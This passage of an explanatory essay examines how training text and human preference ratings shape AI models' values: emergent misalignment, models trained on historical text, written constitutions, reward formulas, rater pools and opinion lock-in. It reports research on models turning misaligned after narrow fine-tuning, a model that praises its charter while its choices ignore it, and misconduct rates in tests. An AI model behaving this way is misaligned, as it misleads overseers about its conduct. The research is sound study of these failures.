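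The 2026 paper traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the share to as much as 45.4%. On this account, the bad examples brought out a character that the model could already portray. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

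*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of task performance. However, Tice and colleagues found that adding positive portrayals of AI to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Hard work is not bad conduct

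Neither set of experiments tests a shift toward difficult but well-meant work. Tice and colleagues varied how text portrays AI, not how people treat each other. Betley and co-authors trained models on harmful examples, whereas a surgeon describing a rare complication or an engineer explaining a subtle bug is trying to help. The security-course result is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that even dangerous material does little broad harm when its purpose is clearly good.

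A skewed record could still mislead a model about how people usually behave. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests, of which 30 are dishonest. A chatbot settles 900 simple requests, 5 of them dishonest, and passes the other 100 to staff. Dishonest requests make up 3% of the total but 25% of those in the staff's correspondence. A model that learned about customers only from this correspondence would overestimate the rate of dishonesty about eightfold, even if every employee had behaved well.

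As in the invoice example, the shop could correct this error using its chatbot's logs, but a developer that saw only the staff's correspondence could not. Researchers could use the invented country described earlier to test whether models draw such conclusions. They would vary how often customers lie in the training text, then see how the model treats a new customer who asks for a refund.

### Older text and older norms

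A developer could rely on old text for examples of decent conduct, but that text would also preserve the norms of its time. The clearest evidence comes from models trained only on historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It performs similarly on basic language and number tasks to a model of the same design trained on the modern web. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also reports reasonable language understanding in a model trained on a much smaller historical collection.

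Moral judgements have changed more than basic language. Yakura and colleagues had talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, judge 12 practices, including contraception, the death penalty and paid work for married women. The models gave opposite answers on ten. Talkie answered that spanking a misbehaving child is justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse".

That result exaggerates the general difference because the researchers deliberately chose contested subjects. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to take sides, and its later training may have shaped its views as much as its pretraining text did. Still, *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained on text from 1800 to 1875, which preserved prejudices about empire and gender. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, so such a model may reflect what people published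 better than how they behaved.

Developers have archives that include recent text, so they don't face a gap of a century, and few opinions on those 12 subjects will reverse in five years. New situations pose a greater risk. For example, many people may find it hurtful to receive a condolence letter written by a chatbot, but text from before 2022 would contain hardly any examples of someone receiving one.

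Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show why it can be harmful to assume that values don't change. Their mathematical model is about personal assistants, but it also helps show what could happen if an AI model learned about values from an ageing archive. Each year, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fraction λ (lambda) of the way toward the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction α (alpha) of the way toward that estimate, and a fraction w of the way toward the values that suit present circumstances, which keep changing.

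If those circumstances change at a steady pace, and we ignore social influence and random changes, the equations imply that the user ends up behind them by:

lag in years = (1 + α/λ) / w

When w is 0.5, the lag is 2 years without an assistant (α = 0). With α at 0.2, the lag is 2.8 years if the assistant updates quickly (λ = 0.5) and 10 years if it updates slowly (λ = 0.05). If the assistant never updates, the lag keeps growing. Users in the model may not notice the lag, because they trust an assistant whose values match their own, even when both are out of date.

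In the model, the best values are those that suit present circumstances, which isn't always true. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can be morally necessary. Older text may preserve norms worth keeping, but a developer that relies on it without checking also keeps norms people had good reason to abandon.

### Written principles as a substitute

Developers can also write down the values they want a model to have. Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution, a detailed description of the character it wants Claude to have, and uses it at several stages of training. Claude writes training material based on the constitution, including conversations, answers and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic gives reasons for what it asks because it expects reasons to carry over to new situations better than bare rules. A company can revise such a document much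 faster than millions of people can produce new examples.

Later training can also move a model away from the archive it was trained on. Levine and colleagues first tuned the model talkie on etiquette and letter-writing manuals to keep it true to its period. They then used a modern Claude model to judge its answers, and an earlier version of talkie began to speak in listicles.

Kutasov and colleagues offer evidence that training examples improve a model's behavior more when they include the reasons for it. When they trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical, its rate of misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on about 85 million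 tokens of the examples closer to the test.

This seems to favour the essay on patience over the thousand exchanges. But Claude had already learned from a vast amount of ordinary text, so it had many examples to connect the reasons to. The training conversations were also examples, since each applied principles to a particular person's problem.

### Why principles still need examples

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle the unclear ones. The Spec therefore includes a few sample answers, often to hard questions near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the newest examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI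 wants in difficult cases.

OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The update also removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). No document could list all of those norms, so the model has to learn most of them from text or from raters' judgements.

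An experiment with invented rules shows how weak a principle can be without examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to choose crews for trading ships. They trained a large model first on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, then on 8,192 choices in which the crew that satisfied the charter was also the cheapest. When the cheapest crew later differed from the one that satisfied the charter, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

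The researchers repeated this but changed 164 of the choices (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it described and endorsed the rules about as well as before. A developer who asked only about its principles would not have noticed the change in its choices.

In another test, all the choices followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven rules. The large model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on text about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers also replaced examples of those two rules in the earlier text with descriptions.

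Baines and colleagues made up the rules so that nothing the models had learned before could affect the results. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how a model would apply a familiar principle such as patience, which appears in many old examples. It is more relevant to a new norm that people have stated but rarely written examples of. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may have better methods.

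### Values outside work

Models also learn about decency from text that isn't about work. People will keep writing novels, arguing about politics and describing their families whether or not AI processes their invoices. Requests for practical advice on Reddit also held up in ChatGPT's first six months. If these sources teach the same values, losing text about ordinary work will do little harm.

Different kinds of text probably teach much the same values, but each has its own bias. Stories usually need conflict, so few novelists spend a page on a shop assistant who takes back a faulty kettle without fuss. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction taught Claude to expect bad behaviour from AI. Families show each other a lot of kindness, but mostly in speech that nobody records. People arguing online often state what they think is right while treating each other badly.

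Personal conversations may also be moving to AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe people asking a chatbot about a failing relationship or a moral dilemma when they might once have asked a friend or consulted their own conscience. Conversations between friends were unlikely to be published anyway, so the larger loss to the public record comes when a chatbot replaces a forum post that would have received several kind or blunt replies.

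The loss of text about work may also be smaller than the example of a thousand exchanges suggests. Companies generally keep customer-service conversations private, so relatively few would have reached a public archive. Stack Overflow is public, but it has a reputation for being unwelcoming, so a model could have learned impatience from it as well as helpfulness.

Text about work is most valuable for showing courtesy between people who owe each other little, such as a clerk explaining the same form to the twentieth applicant of the day or a supplier telling a customer that they have paid twice. Novelists and families record fewer examples of such courtesy, and companies now give this kind of work to chatbots.

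## Whose preferences remain in the data used to align models

A model trained on few examples of courtesy at work could still learn it from people who judge its answers. A developer shows a rater two replies to a customer who has paid an invoice twice, asks which is better, and trains the model to write more like the one the rater chose. Choosing between two replies takes much less time than writing one, so ratings could make up for much of the missing text, but the model then learns the raters' tastes.

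### How choices become a reward

Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it assumes that a rater's choice depends only on the gap between the rewards of the two answers:

chance that a rater prefers X to Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of X − reward of Y))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training finds the rewards that make the raters' choices most likely. It can recover only the gaps, because rewards of 3 and 2 fit the choices as well as rewards of 103 and 102. The formula also assumes that all raters share the same rewards and that their choices differ only by chance.

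Suppose payment reminder X mentions a late fee and reminder Y doesn't. People in group A, who have run small businesses, prefer X 70% of the time. People in group B, who have struggled with bills, prefer X 30% of the time. With equal numbers of raters from each group, the pooled preference for X is 50% and the reward gap is zero. If 80% of the raters come from group A, the pooled preference is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. The reward gap is then ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49, even though preferences within each group haven't changed.

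The model's behaviour can shift much further than the raters' average. Developers usually train it to earn a high reward while penalising it for straying from its earlier behaviour. If training fully succeeds, the result is:

odds of X over Y after training = odds before × e^(reward gap / τ)

Here τ (tau) is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model wrote the two reminders equally often before this training. With a reward gap of 0.49, it will mention the late fee 62% of the time if τ is 1, 88% if τ is 0.25 and 99% if τ is 0.1. With equal numbers of raters from the two groups, it would stay at 50% for any τ. A moderate imbalance among raters can therefore almost eliminate the reminder that one group prefers. Some developers train directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model, but the most common method relies on the same formula.

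Preference data can become skewed when different people do the rating, when developers ask about a narrower set of tasks, or when raters don't make their choices independently.

### Who does the rating

Of the 40 contractors who rated outputs for OpenAI's InstructGPT, 19 answered a survey about themselves. About three-quarters of those 19 were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, with 75% as a soft cutoff. In the same year as InstructGPT, Anthropic instead chose crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

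Some developers have since moved toward specialists, as xAI did when it laid off about 500 generalist annotators. These decisions don't show who now compares answers to everyday questions. If accountants replaced crowdworkers in rating AI-written invoices, they would catch more wrong tax rates. But they have no special expertise in judging whether the covering note sounds rude, and they may be used to a brisker tone than their clients are.

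The make-up of the rater pool matters only if groups of raters disagree, and sometimes they hardly do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements of which action was preferable in a set of scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally inclined to choose actions that showed a given trait. This is some evidence that changing the age or nationality of raters would not greatly change what a model learns. However, two groups can choose the cautious action equally often while disagreeing about when caution is right. The comparison also did not cover occupation, which is what changes when professionals replace crowdworkers.

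### Rubrics, automatic checks and tone

Developers can train a model without raters when a program can check the answer, as in maths and much of coding. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success of this method drew attention to open-ended tasks, whose answers no program can check. Rubrics extend training to those tasks because a judge, often another model, can check each criterion separately.

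*Writer-R1* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended writing, scores an answer by dividing the points it earns by the points available. The importance of tone depends on whether the rubric includes it and how many points it carries. The instructions for writing a rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) classify critical facts and safety checks as "Essential" and style as "Optional".

Suppose a rubric for a payment reminder lists three essential facts, worth 5 points each, and one optional item about warmth, worth 1. A cold but complete letter scores 15 out of 16, while a warm letter without the bank details scores 11. This order is sensible because the customer can't pay without the details. The model can still learn to be warm despite the low weight. Once all of its attempts contain the facts, warmth is the only item that separates them, so reinforcement learning will reward it.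 The greater danger is that nobody writes an item about warmth, or that the judge can't recognise it.

Comparisons avoid this problem because a rater can prefer the kinder of two letters without being able to explain why it is kinder. But nobody can tell from a click whether the rater chose the letter for its kindness or its length, whereas anyone can read a rubric and object to it. Chen and colleagues also describe rubrics meant to capture what users expect but never say.

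*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows how tone can get lost even when people ask for it. The team at OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank answers to value-laden questions, rate criteria for a good answer and suggest their own. The team removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or too subjective to apply. They then made a shorter list for each question, with up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict.

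In one question, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full list of criteria included a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded the manager, and a clear moral objection. The short list dropped both, perhaps because they conflict, but kept the legal warning and the challenge to the stereotype. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, the short list kept a neutral and culturally sensitive tone. Rubrics can therefore cover tone, but condensing them may remove the tone criteria where people disagree about which tone is right.

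Cost also affects which comparisons people are asked to make. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information in a comparison is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that a person prefers the first response. The product is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to be chosen and 0.0475 when p is 95%. Other things being equal, a developer learns about five times as much from the even comparison, so it has a reason to stop asking people to choose between a polite letter and a rude one. This does no harm as long as the model still predicts the answer correctly.

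### Raters who consult a chatbot

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had used crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience of such work, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them. Six of the 44 kept the answers in their data without any special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite two earlier estimates. In one, 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. In the other, 34% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, said they had used one for open-ended questions.

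These figures concern written answers. Raters who only have to click save less effort by using a chatbot, so fewer may use one, though pasting in two letters and asking which is better isn't hard. The effect on a reward could be large. Suppose 100 raters are evenly split between two letters, but 40 of them copy a chatbot that picks X. The other 60 are still evenly split, so X gets 40 + 30 = 70 votes. The reward gap is 0.85, the same as if every rater were in group A.

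A text detector can't catch this because a click has no wording. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead measure what raters add beyond a chatbot's answers. The developer has a chatbot make the same comparisons, then groups together those on which it gave the same verdict. Within each group, a rater's score is:

score = agreement with others on the same comparison − agreement with others across different comparisons

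Careful raters respond to the letters they read, so they might agree 70% of the time on the same pair of letters and 55% across different pairs, which gives a score of 0.15. Someone who copies the chatbot gives the same verdict throughout the group, so the two rates are equal and the score is about zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats, and it was the most robust of the methods they compared. It works best when the developer and the cheats use the same chatbot, and it can't reliably catch people who form their own view and then adjust it to match a chatbot's. An honest rater with unusual tastes could also get a low score, so a developer who dismissed every low scorer might lose some of the raters who make a panel diverse.

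### When a narrow pool is a problem

Coyne argues that whether raters should resemble the public depends on what their ratings are for. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning their decision counts because they represent the people it affects, even if the developer disagrees.

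The questions in this table are based on Coyne's examples, and the answers about experts follow from the same reasoning.

| Question for the rater | What the rating provides | Would experts be better raters? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this dose of medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes |
| Is this word offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | Only if they know or share those views |
| Should the model take sides in a political dispute? | Authority | No, because they don't represent the public |
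| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | An extension of the developer's judgement | Only if they share the developer's taste |

Replacing crowdworkers with doctors should therefore make a model more accurate about medicine but weaken any claim that the public chose its politics. That claim was already weak with the original crowdworkers, who weren't a random sample of the population. Coyne adds that a panel has authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

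It is harder to say who should judge everyday tact. Coyne leaves style largely to developers, who own the product and have a reputation to protect, but treats the cultural appropriateness of a tone as a matter of community standards. A company can decide whether its chatbot sounds cheerful, but whether a payment reminder humiliates its recipient depends on how people in that position feel, and a panel without any of them is poor evidence. For harms like this, Coyne argues that including a wide range of people on the panel matters more than matching the population's proportions.

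By the same reasoning, a developer that wants to learn what a community finds offensive will mostly learn what its own staff find offensive if it dismisses raters who disagree with them. It may then tell the public that it followed independent judgements. Coyne recommends collecting ratings of facts, offensiveness and style separately, with different raters and instructions for each. This would cost more than asking one group which answer is better overall.

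### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no preferences to report, although this discussion assumes they do. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the method described above. In one dataset, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, although the requests differed mainly in wording.

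Purely random answers would do limited damage. If 30% of group A clicked at random, its preference for X would fall from 70% to 64%, which weakens the reward gap without reversing it. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters leaned toward lower harm scores. The less consistent half scored prompts about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

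The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, since a person can be consistently too strict. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. Removing them is also a decision about whose preferences count. A developer couldn't avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting from particular groups, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

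A developer that stopped collecting ratings of the blandest exchanges, such as greetings, would lose very little. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of these cases, including every one where the content was generic. Ratings of a letter that refuses a refund to someone in difficulty are more valuable, because people have reasons to care how it is worded.

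### Preferences that models have already shaped

Even sincere and consistent raters may have picked up some of their preferences from a chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can trap a whole population in a false belief. Suppose a user thinks late fees are always fair. The chatbot learns this opinion from its users and repeats it, and the user takes the answer as independent confirmation. The user becomes more confident and the chatbot learns from that confidence, so the same opinion is counted again.

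In their mathematical model, people also keep gathering evidence of their own, which pulls them toward the truth. The repeated counting overwhelms this evidence when:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users, both kinds of trust need to be only slightly above 0.1 to meet the condition, where 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own. A billion users wouldn't necessarily meet it, because trust in any one person's opinion tends to fall as the group grows. The model also leaves out forces that counter lock-in, such as fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge that don't depend on users.

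Qiu and colleagues simulated the process by having 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play users who repeatedly consulted another copy, which summarised the users' views. On all four topics tested, the simulated users converged near one extreme. The researchers then looked for signs of the same process among real people in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, using messages about morality, politics and religion. Over a year, the variety of ideas in these messages fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one.

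The researchers call this early-stage evidence. When they followed the heaviest users individually and controlled for other influences, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after new versions arrived, but only two results were statistically significant. Messages to a chatbot also show what people want help with, which can change without any change in their values.

There is better evidence that chatbots can change people's minds at all. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effects lasted at least two months. That change was presumably for the better, but it still means that preferences collected from people who have used a chatbot partly reflect its influence.

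Lock-in would make everyone more alike, but user feedback could also drive models apart. If groups A and B used different chatbots and each company learned only from its own users, the reward gap for mentioning a late fee would be +0.85 at one company and −0.85 at the other. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility with American political parties in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*.

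Törnberg and colleagues draw on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. This held even when participants earned money for accurate answers. They then trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback based on opinion surveys. One model in each pair got feedback that was 90% Democratic, and the other got 90% Republican feedback. They tested the trained models on 160 new questions that divide the parties. The paired models gave different answers to 12% of the questions in one model family, 21% in another and 41% in a third. On average, the differences followed party lines in every run.

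A 90–10 split is deliberately extreme, and with gentler training the paired models differed on less than 4% of questions in the two families tested. The process can reinforce itself only if users notice the differences and sort themselves further, and nobody has shown that they would. In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, the process reinforced itself only when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback.

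### Repairing preference data

A developer can recruit a panel that reflects the public. *What are human values* (2024) describes a trial of this approach with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, including one about advice on abortion. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the result was fair even if their own value didn't win. The highest-ranked values often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, although nobody had labelled them experts.

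That result depends on someone on the panel having the relevant experience. If chatbots have written all the payment reminders for ten years, a panel can still include people who know how it feels to receive one, but it may no longer include anyone who knows which wording gets an embarrassed customer to phone and arrange to pay in instalments.

Panels also predict a crowd's preferences better than an individual's. When Hitzig and colleagues scored new answers with their crowd-written criteria, the scores matched the crowd's overall order for about 75% of pairs of answers, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. Consulting people doesn't necessarily give them authority, either. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and made some changes where they didn't. OpenAI kept the final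 say, so this was closer to collecting evidence than to sharing the decision.

A developer can reweight an unbalanced panel, much as the accountant reweighted the invoices. With 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B, weights of 0.625 and 2.5 bring the pooled preference back to 50%. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 64 equally weighted raters, because 20 raters carry half the total weight. The developer has to know which groups matter, and reweighting cannot recover the preferences of a group with no raters. Weighting raters by their apparent reliability can make the imbalance worse. If a developer assumes that everyone shares group A's preferences, members of group B seem to make a mistake 70% of the time.

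Companies can similarly pool feedback from different audiences. When Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced partisan feedback with feedback drawn from the whole population, disagreement between paired models fell from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%. They ran this test only once, with one very small model. Pooling also requires someone to decide how much each group should count, and it hides disagreement by giving everybody the same compromise. In the late-fee example, the pooled reward gap of zero matches neither group's preferences.

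Separate reward models would preserve the disagreement. Liu and colleagues describe several designs that fit different rewards to different people or groups. These designs need enough comparisons from each person or group, and the people with the least common views will usually have supplied the fewest. Törnberg and colleagues tried a related approach, training single models on feedback labelled with the user's party. One model gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while another did so for only 3–4%. When personalisation works, it may amount to telling people what they already believe.

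Separate rewards also can't settle cases where both groups must receive the same answer, such as a company's standard reminder letter. A developer might want to choose the letter people care about most, but the comparisons don't measure how much anyone cares. A group that feels strongly but chooses carelessly can produce the same 70% preference rate as a group that cares little but always notices the difference.

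AI feedback guided by written principles depends least on new ratings. In Constitutional AI, people write the principles and a model judges which answers follow them. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback did about as well as human feedback, or better, at much lower cost. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public picks the principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to draw principles from the reasons and values people give.

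However, the model that applies the principles has leanings of its own. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content-moderation judgements with those of people from different groups. When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other moderation datasets, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa. When they used the same dataset for the models and the people, the closest group varied from model to model.

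A representative sample of the public could write the rule "be considerate to people who are grieving", but a model's interpretation of "considerate" would still come mostly from existing text written by people. That text contains little about how it feels to get a condolence letter from a chatbot, so the developer would have to ask people who have received one.
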